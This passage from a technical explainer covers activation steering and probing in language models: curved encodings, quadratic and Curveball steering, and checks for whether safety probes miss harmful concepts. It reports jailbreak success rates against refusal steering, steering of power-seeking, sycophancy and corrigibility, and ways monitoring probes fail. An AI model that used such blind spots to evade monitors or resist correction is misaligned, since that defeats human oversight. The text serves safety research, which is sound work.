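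Removing the concept is easier than adding it. If the developer steers only prompts that have the concept, a vector of +3 removes it every time. The same asymmetry holds for a ball inside a shell. In a space with many dimensions, a vector of length 3 in any direction moves the ball of radius 1 to roughly the shell's distance from the center, but no single vector moves the whole shell into the ball. Because a fixed vector can work well in one direction and fail in the other, a developer who tests only adding or only removing a concept could miss the problem.

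### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works better along a curve than along a straight line. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations of all the questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path between the two days' averages. They compared a path that followed the curve with a straight one, which is the path a difference-in-means vector takes as its strength rises from 0 to 1.

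The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single answer. This may be because a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes 0.22 from the centre of the circle, far from every day.

The researchers also measured how unnatural the outputs were. They fitted a curve to the output probabilities of the model's normal answers, then added up how far the model's output probabilities were from the nearest point on that curve at each point along a path.

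| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Letters and ages lie on open curves, so the advantage isn't limited to circles. The researchers also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the ones they found followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did.

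However, the straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so a developer who wants to turn Monday completely into Thursday gets the same output either way. The curve helps only with partial steering.

Gupta and colleagues found that these smooth changes appear only when the steering happens near the output. On the same questions, steering at layer 2 changed the output in steps. The questions may also matter, because the names of the seven days take up 74% of the next-token probability after them, but only 2% in the ordinary sentences that Gupta and colleagues used for their main test. The smooth path at layer 28 may therefore describe an answer the model is about to give more than how it stores the day. The comparison with the straight line at layer 28 is still valid, but the curve may not have the same advantage in earlier layers.

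Partial steering makes more sense for a continuous quantity, such as the mean a model estimates from a list of random numbers. When Sarfati and colleagues steered that estimate along a straight line, the model's predictions moved far from any normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the numbers it had seen. Steering along the curve kept the predictions much closer to such a distribution.

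In all these cases, the researchers knew the order of the values before they fitted a curve. Nobody has an equivalent ordering for harmful intent. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the concepts that still need testing.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the two effects. Let s be a steering direction of length 1, r the activation's norm, and v the direction of the part of the activation that is perpendicular to s, also with length 1. A rotation that keeps the norm gives

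steered activation = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)v)

where γ is the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and s. A γ of 0 means that they are perpendicular, and a γ of 1 that they point the same way.

For example, take an activation of norm 10 that is perpendicular to s, and set γ to 0.7:

| Method | Amount along s | Amount perpendicular to s | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 10 | 10 |
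| Rotation | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation, then multiplying the norm by 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Adding s until γ is 0.7 | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

The three steered activations point in the same direction and differ only in length. Rotating an activation toward the concept shrinks all its other components, whereas addition leaves them unchanged.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared these and other methods on seven models, steering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They measured damage to fluency by perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probabilities to ordinary text. With γ at 0.7, multiplying the norm by 1.2 made perplexity about 1.8 times lower than rotation alone, while the effect on the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. At high strengths, adding the vector until the activation reached the same angle also harmed fluency and general knowledge test scores less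 than rotation did. They tried no multiplier above 1.2, so a larger one might work better.

One proposed explanation is that a longer activation has more room for information unrelated to the concept. That can't be the whole reason, because normalisation removes the overall length before the next step uses the activation. The difference must build up later, through updates that change the direction of a longer activation less.

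These gains are not evidence that the concepts are encoded by magnitude. Probes that used only the norm did about as well as guessing on the same concepts, and changing the norm hardly changed the steered behaviour. Choosing a better norm reduced the damage steering did to the model's other abilities, even though the concept itself seemed to depend on direction.

### A push from a quadratic probe

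A quadratic probe offers a way to handle the slab. Zhu and Khalili steer by moving an activation in the direction that raises a probe's score fastest, which is the gradient of the score. For a linear probe, the gradient is w everywhere, so every activation gets the same push. For a quadratic probe with the score xᵀWx + w·x + b, it is

push = 2Wx + w

which changes with x. In the blurred slab from the section on encodings, the score was 1.10 − 0.44x², so the push is −0.89x. An activation at +3 moves down and one at −3 moves up. With a strength of 1.125, both arrive at 0.

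If the activations with and without the concept form two Gaussian groups, the push from the best quadratic probe is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)

This is a pull towards the average activation with the concept, minus a pull towards the average activation without it. Each pull is strongest in directions where its group varies little. If the groups have equal covariances, x cancels out and the push is again a fixed vector.

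A quadratic probe still can't move each day of the week to the next one on the circle, because its forward and backward pushes cancel out over the seven days. A more flexible probe could push all seven days forward, but it would have to push some points between them backward, because its score must return to its starting value after a full turn.

A quadratic push also takes little computation. It multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant, as a linear layer does, so a developer can often build it into the weights of a neighbouring layer in advance. Zhu and Khalili prove that probes with higher powers don't have this property. Steering the residual stream directly usually needs extra computation.

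Their clearest gains were in truthfulness. They asked models questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score in the table is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by avoiding every question.

| Steering method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
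| Quadratic probe | 20.4% | 20.7% |
| Linear probe | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| Difference in means | 18.8% | 16.4% |
| Rotation in a fixed plane | 18.8% | 17.6% |
| Rotation towards one direction | 19.3% | 17.1% |

Replacing the quadratic probe's changing push on Llama with the average push over the training data lowered the score from 20.4% to 13.5%, almost the same as for the linear probe. The quadratic probe's advantage therefore came from adapting the push to each activation rather than from a better fixed direction. Quadratic steering did make Llama somewhat less fluent, with a loss on ordinary text of 2.41, compared with 2.13 for the linear probe.

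The results on refusal are much less clear. Zhu and Khalili used steering to make Llama-2-7B refuse more harmful requests, then tested it with three automated jailbreak methods. The attacks succeeded 9%, 4% and 1% of the time with quadratic steering, compared with 10%, 7.8% and 1% for difference in means and 0%, 4.4% and 1% for rotation towards one direction. They state that quadratic steering had the lowest success rate on all three attacks, but in their table rotation had the lowest rate on the first. With rotation, however, the model scored about three points lower on maths problems than with quadratic steering.

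Changing the number of products in the quadratic probe affected the attacks' success rates about as much as changing the method did. With one to sixteen products, the second attack succeeded 1% to 5% of the time and the third 0.5% to 5%, with no steady trend. So these results don't show that refusal needs a quadratic push. The linear probe also classified harmful prompts about as well as the quadratic probe.

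Quadratic steering lowered the model's preference for sycophantic answers by 0.078, compared with 0.036 for a linear probe and 0.040 for difference in means. It was also better at raising that preference, by 0.032 compared with 0.005 and 0.007. These are large relative gains but small changes in behaviour. Every method used the same four strengths, so part of the gap could come from quadratic pushes being longer at the same strength. The methods had much more similar effects on corrigibility, the model's willingness to accept correction.

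### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) also makes the push depend on the activation. It describes each activation by products of its numbers, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, and keeps the main directions of variation among them. It computes a difference in means in this new space, moves the activation by a fixed step there, and looks for an ordinary activation that roughly matches the result. It also adds back, unchanged, any part of the original activation that the new space can't reproduce.

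In the slab example, squaring the values would make the two averages differ. A step from 9 to 0 in the squared value would then correspond to moving both +3 and −3 to the middle.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters. For four behaviours, they measured how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question. For four tones of writing, they had another model rate the change on a 100-point scale.

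| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, Curveball | Phi, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

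Curveball did better than the fixed vector in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five, and one was a tie. The biggest difference, in Curveball's favour, was for corrigibility in Phi, but the fixed vector did slightly better on the same behaviour in Llama. In Phi, the fixed vector had hardly any effect on the four behaviours, though it changed the model's tone a lot. It may have been too weak for the two-choice questions.

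Raval and colleagues argue that Curveball outperforms fixed vectors because activations lie on curved surfaces. They tested this directly only on artificial data, with two groups of points on a sphere. As the sphere's curvature increased, fixed vectors increasingly pushed points off its surface, and Curveball's advantage grew. But a more curved sphere is also smaller. The radius shrank by a factor of 200 between the lowest and highest curvatures while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so the fixed vectors also overshot by more.

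For real activations, Raval and colleagues trained small networks to compress each activation into a short code and rebuild it. They then calculated the ratio of the distance between two activations along the learned surface to the straight-line distance between their codes. They interpret ratios other than 1 as evidence of curvature, but the ratio can't distinguish bending from stretching. As they define it, the ratio would be 2 for a flat surface if the rebuilding network doubled every length.

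They also found that the best steering vector differed between clusters of activations in Llama's corrigibility data. This is good evidence that a single vector is a compromise, but the same result could occur without a curve. For example, harmful requests in chemistry and computer security could each have their own direction, and a separate fixed vector for each topic would then work well.

### Curved encoding or better tuning?

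Adapting the strength of a push to each activation, while keeping its direction fixed, can be useful even if a concept lies along a single direction. Suppose a developer wants to raise a concept to a level of 5. An activation at 1 needs a push of 4, but an activation at 4 needs a push of only 1. A fixed push of 4 would take the second activation to 8, which could make the text less fluent.

The push from the rotation methods in Zhu and Khalili's truthfulness test depends on the activation, like the quadratic probe's. On Llama, rotation towards one direction scored 19.3%, close to the quadratic probe's 20.4% and well above the linear probe's 13.3%. On Gemma, the quadratic probe scored about three points higher than the better rotation method. That lead could come from a curved encoding, the quadratic probe's extra weights, or chance, since scores on Gemma varied by one to two points between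 runs. A fairer test would compare the quadratic probe's push with one along a linear probe's direction, with the strength tuned for each activation.

The way researchers grade steering may also favour some methods. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. The sycophancy results and Curveball's largest gains come from two-choice questions. In Llama's written answers, the fixed vector did better than Curveball on three of the four tones.

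*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to the linear picture. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces a different behaviour at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated one. Neither result should be possible if directions always represented concepts and longer vectors represented stronger versions of them.

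These experiments show that a language model can respond very nonlinearly to the magnitude of a steering vector. They don't show that the model normally stores concepts by magnitude, because Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, and the steered activations may be unlike any that ordinary text produces. Even so, a developer who tests a vector at one strength can't assume that doubling the strength gives more of the same behaviour, or that two tested vectors remain safe when combined.

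The experiments give good evidence that a fixed vector is often not the best intervention. The evidence for curvature is strong for days, numbers and other ordered quantities, but weak for refusal and other safety behaviours, where the gains are small, inconsistent or open to simpler explanations.

### Steering in public products

There seems to be no public evidence that any company steers the activations of a model in its products away from harmful intent. The safeguards that Anthropic and Google have described use activations to detect harmful conversations. A company could use steering without announcing it, so the failure rate of steering vectors in public products is unknown.

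Side effects are one likely reason for caution about steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening refusal made a model worse at many benchmark tasks, even on safe inputs unrelated to refusal. The paper concludes that developers need to understand and address these side effects before they deploy such methods. A steering vector that is always on affects every answer, whereas a probe leaves the answer unchanged unless it flags something.

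In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with the vectors that single neurons add to the residual stream. These worked about as well as steering vectors from trained methods. Inside the model, each neuron adds its vector in proportion to its activation, so the direction stays fixed while the strength depends on the context. The paper doesn't describe a safeguard in any product.

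## How can a developer test whether a probe is missing a concept?

A developer can train more flexible probes on the same activations and check whether they catch harmful prompts that the linear probe misses. In a small text classifier built as a puzzle, this method revealed a concept that a linear probe could not detect at all and traced it to a single axis. However, a flexible probe can learn to compute a concept that the model never computed, and all standard probes miss some encodings. Every comparison also needs labelled examples.

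### Four probes on the same activations

The comparison is fair only if every probe reads the same layer and tokens and combines token scores by the same rule. The developer trains each probe on one set of prompts, sets its threshold on a second set so that it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and counts what it catches in a third. It makes sense to start with the simplest probe:

| Probe | What it would mean if this probe worked |
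|---|---|
| Linear probe, tried at several layers | The concept is linearly readable at that layer |
| Norm alone | Activations with the concept are longer or shorter overall |
| Quadratic probe on a few principal components | The concept may form a slab or a ball, differ in spread, or depend on a product of two values |
| Small MLP on the whole activation | The boundary is more complicated, or the concept lies outside those components |

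The last three results matter only if the linear probe does clearly worse. For the norm, the developer should also test a middle range of values, which a single threshold can't pick out.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows that the MLP can be small, describing one with 128 hidden units trained to recognise true medical answers. To limit overfitting, the researchers set aside a tenth of the training data and used it to decide when to stop training early. They compared this MLP with logistic regression and difference in means at the same layer, which helps distinguish a curved encoding from a badly chosen linear direction.

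If all four probes fail, the model may not represent the concept at that layer, the labels may be wrong, or the model may encode the concept in a way none of the probes can detect.

### A country on the food axis

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* is a good test of these checks because one feature was known to be encoded nonlinearly. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a classifier to detect eight features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, where each activation has 64 numbers, the classifier encodes seven of the features linearly. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the classifier represents it.

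The eighth feature is whether the text mentions a country. One entrant got these results:

| Classifier for "country" | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.487 |
| Norm alone | 0.21, or 0.79 with the sign reversed |
| Quadratic probe on eight principal components | 0.973 |
| Square of the value along the "food" axis | 0.976 |
| MLP | 0.987 |

For each of the other seven features, the linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.995 and the MLP did no better. The classifier's own answers about countries were more than 95% accurate, so the information had to be somewhere in the activation.

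The entrant then checked whether the MLP could have computed "country" from two other features. For each of the 21 pairs of other features, the entrant tested whether "both", "either" or "exactly one" matched the country label. The best of these 63 rules matched the label 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The norm result showed that texts mentioning a country have shorter activations on average. Length alone was too weak a signal to explain the MLP's success, so the entrant fitted a quadratic probe. The probe's score has the form

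score = xᵀAx + w·x + b

where A is a table with a weight for every pair of components. The weights are hard to interpret one at a time. Take the score 5 − x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − x₂². It seems to depend on x₁ and x₂ in a complicated way, but it equals 5 − (x₁ + x₂)², so only the sum of the two numbers matters.

Any quadratic score can be rewritten like this:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each q is an eigenvector of A, with length 1 and at right angles to the others. Its eigenvalue λ is the weight on the squared value along q. In the small example, the eigenvalues are −2 and 0, and the eigenvector for −2 is (0.71, 0.71), the diagonal.

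The puzzle's eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The first is more than three times the size of the next, so most of the score depends on one axis. Because this eigenvalue is negative, the score falls as a text moves away from zero in either direction along that axis. Texts that mention a country therefore lie in a slab around zero, with the other texts on both sides.

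The size of an eigenvalue depends on how widely the activations spread along its direction, so the entrant also tested the main axis alone. The activations' squared value along that axis gave an AUROC of 0.944. The axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe direction for "food", where 1 would mean the same direction, and at most 0.4 with those for the remaining features. The sign of the value on the food axis shows whether a text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. The two features were statistically independent, so the classifier wasn't relying on foods and countries appearing together.

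Other encodings would produce different eigenvalues. If one class forms a ball inside a shell formed by the other, several eigenvalues have similar magnitudes and the same sign. If a signal's sign depends on the topic, the score is a product x₁x₂, which gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal magnitude.

Another entrant found that a linear probe would have worked one step earlier. Just before this layer's output, 53 of the 64 numbers were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those 53 identified countries with 98.1% accuracy. The network then replaced all negative numbers with zero, which erased the linear copy and left the slab. This is a good reason to try a linear probe at several layers before using a nonlinear one.

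BlueDot constructed this puzzle, and the classifier is not a language model like those that safety probes monitor. The result shows that the checks can find a magnitude code, but not how often language models use such codes. The norm check would also be weaker in a language model, where one axis among thousands hardly changes the norm.

### Too many products

A full quadratic probe on 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million second-order coefficients, one for each square and each distinct pair. (The 17 million weights mentioned earlier count each distinct pair twice.) A quadratic probe on eight principal components has only 36.

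Even a moderate number of products of probe scores can cause overfitting. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested whether probes could tell if a subject and a verb agree in number. They scored both words with 30 linear probes, then trained classifiers on the resulting 60 scores. Agreement depends on a product of the two words' scores, because singular goes with singular and plural with plural. On the largest of their three models, the AUROC was 0.755 for a linear classifier, 0.872 for a full quadratic one, and 0.955 for one with a single product of weighted sums. The full quadratic classifier scored at least 0.995 on its training data, so some of the patterns it learned did not carry over to new examples.

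Using principal components avoids this problem but can discard the concept if it accounts for only a small part of the variation in the activations. In the puzzle, the quadratic probe's AUROC was 0.86 with two components and about 0.99 with twelve. A developer should therefore try several numbers of components, and also try a quadratic probe like Zhu and Khalili's, which learns its own few directions from the whole activation. Oldfield and colleagues' truncated polynomial classifiers are another option.

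### A probe that works out the answer itself

An MLP probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the activations don't contain the answer in a usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label.

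Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and by 21.6 points on the control task, so its tiny advantage on tagging could come entirely from its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the MLP much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common method for preventing overfitting, did not reliably increase selectivity.

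A developer could build a control task for a safety probe by giving each topic a random label, so that, for example, all chemistry prompts count as "harmful" and all cooking prompts as "harmless". The developer would then test the probes on new prompts about the same topics. Giving each prompt its own random label wouldn't work, because no probe could predict the labels of new prompts. If an MLP probe does much better than a linear probe on the topic task, part of its advantage on real harm labels may come from memorising topics.

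*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in a similar way. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when the researchers patch it in elsewhere. Earlier activations work more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognising position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell the activations that work there from those that don't. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen.

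*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task. The best solution to the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the task it is meant to check. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels, given the activations. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule, and the paper reports that it works without tuning the probe's size.

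A control task also doesn't detect when a probe combines two facts, because the combination generalizes to new examples. Lee and Kondor built a monitor for responses that don't suit the prompt, meaning that the model either helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Its only inputs were a score for the prompt's risk and a score for refusal. A linear classifier on these scores had an AUROC of 0.906, and one that also used their product had 0.976. The second is a better monitor, but the classifier combined the scores itself, as in the example of private records and the public archive.

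### When the probes agree

A concept could still be present even if a linear probe and an MLP perform equally badly. Both kinds of probe failed on the onion code that Csordás and colleagues found, which needed a probe that removes one layer at a time. If the model still recognises the harm when asked directly, the developer has reason to try other layers, other tokens or a specially designed probe.

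All these checks need labelled examples, though sometimes only a few harmful ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues this for several types of probe, including linear and attention probes. But a handful of harmful prompts can't represent every kind of harm. If a model encoded requests about one kind of weapon in an unusual way and the test set contained none of them, every probe could score well even if it missed those requests.

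### Looking for a shape

Some methods look for the shape of a concept instead of testing one classifier after another. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare a list of possible shapes. Each shape predicts how far apart two labels should be. If dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, those two days are 1 apart on a line but in the same place on a circle. For each shape, the method finds the linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that best matches the predicted distances. It then measures the error on new examples:

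stress = Σ(actual distance − predicted distance)² / Σ(predicted distance)²

The shape with the lowest stress fits best. In the main models tested, dates fitted a circle, and intervals such as "every day" or "every month" fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. When the researchers shuffled the labels for durations as a control, the fit became far worse. But the scores for different shapes were often close, and they needed hundreds of resampled tests to determine which shape fitted best.

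The shape also depended on the question. With a question about who was born first, the dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt. With a question about who was born in summer, the same dates formed clusters that a linear probe could separate. A question about harm might likewise make a curved encoding linearly readable.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data determine the shape. Suppose each prompt has a rating z for how serious the harm is. An ordinary regression probe predicts z. Modell's method also chooses what to predict, by finding the function f and the weights w that minimise the average of

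(f(z) − w·x − b)²

while keeping the average of f at 0 and its variance at 1, so that it can't shrink to nothing. Penalties discourage very wiggly functions and large weights. The method then looks for another function, uncorrelated with the first, and repeats. The result is a list of everything about z that a linear probe can read, ordered by how well it can read it.

Modell tested this on the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books in Llama 2-7B. The most readable function was close to the year itself, but linear probes could also roughly separate individual decades. Adding vectors that follow the resulting curve changed the release years the model gave, so the model seems to use this information. For large models, the method may need tens of thousands of examples.

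Neither method would find a slab from yes-or-no labels. With only two values of z, only one f is possible apart from its sign, so Modell's method becomes an ordinary linear probe. Tiblias and colleagues' method would look for two clusters, but no linear projection can bring the two outer groups of a slab together without merging them with the middle group. Both methods are better suited to graded labels, such as the seriousness of a harm.

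### Searching without labels

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) search for shapes without using labels. They start from a sparse autoencoder, which usually spreads a curve over many dictionary features, so that each feature covers only part of it. On the temperature curve in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

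To find features that belong together, the researchers record which ones are active for each activation, writing s = +1 for active and −1 for inactive. They then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other after controlling for the other features. A large positive J means that two features tend to be active together, and a large negative J means that they tend not to be, as might happen with features for Monday and Thursday. Both can indicate a shared shape, so the method groups features with strong positive or negative links.

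This method recovered the known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed in the same comparison, which may be one reason their search found so few circles.

In principle, the method could reveal a slab, because a different feature would respond on each side and the two would never be active together. But Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search unreliable, since many features respond to several things at once. A developer would also need labelled prompts to find out whether a new shape was related to harm.

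Newer tools treat a whole shape as one unit. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that such a tool recovers curved features that ordinary sparse autoencoders break into fragments, though it sometimes splits one feature across several units.

A linear probe can still work when a concept is encoded along a curve, as with days and months. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that the sizes of numbers take up four or five dimensions in three models. The plots show no clear order, but linear probes still predicted the sizes accurately. A developer who finds a curved encoding of harm should therefore measure how many harmful prompts the linear probe misses.

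### Removing the direction

A probe can detect a concept along a direction that the model doesn't use. The necessity check tests this by removing the direction and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. If w has length 1, the edited activation is

x − (w·x)w

which has a value of zero along w and is otherwise unchanged. The developer makes this edit at every token and measures, for example, how often the model still refuses harmful requests.

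An independent researcher ran this check on refusal directions in Gemma-2. The difference-in-means direction detected refusals well, and adding or subtracting it changed how often the model refused. But removing it made refusals 3 percentage points more common. The researcher then removed the main direction of variation within the two groups and computed the difference in means again. Removing this new direction made refusals 17 points less common. The original direction had probably mixed refusal with some other difference between the groups, such as formality or sentence length.

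If removing a direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model may be using a curved encoding, but it may also have another linear copy of the concept, or later layers may rebuild what the edit removed. Editing the curve itself would give stronger evidence of a curved encoding. In the BlueDot puzzle, the second entrant found that the slab was part of a plane in which country texts lie near the centre. Moving other texts towards the centre made the classifier report a country 82.1% of the time, and moving country texts outwards made it stop reporting one 99.2% of the time. The answers for the other seven features hardly changed.

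The entrant also gave every text the same average position in that plane, which cut the accuracy for countries to 50.1%. The other features lost at most about two points. If harmful prompts were in the middle of a slab, removing the slab's axis would similarly move every prompt to the middle, and the model might start refusing harmless requests. A developer should therefore check whether refusals rise or fall on both harmful and harmless prompts, and compare the change with the effect of removing a random direction.
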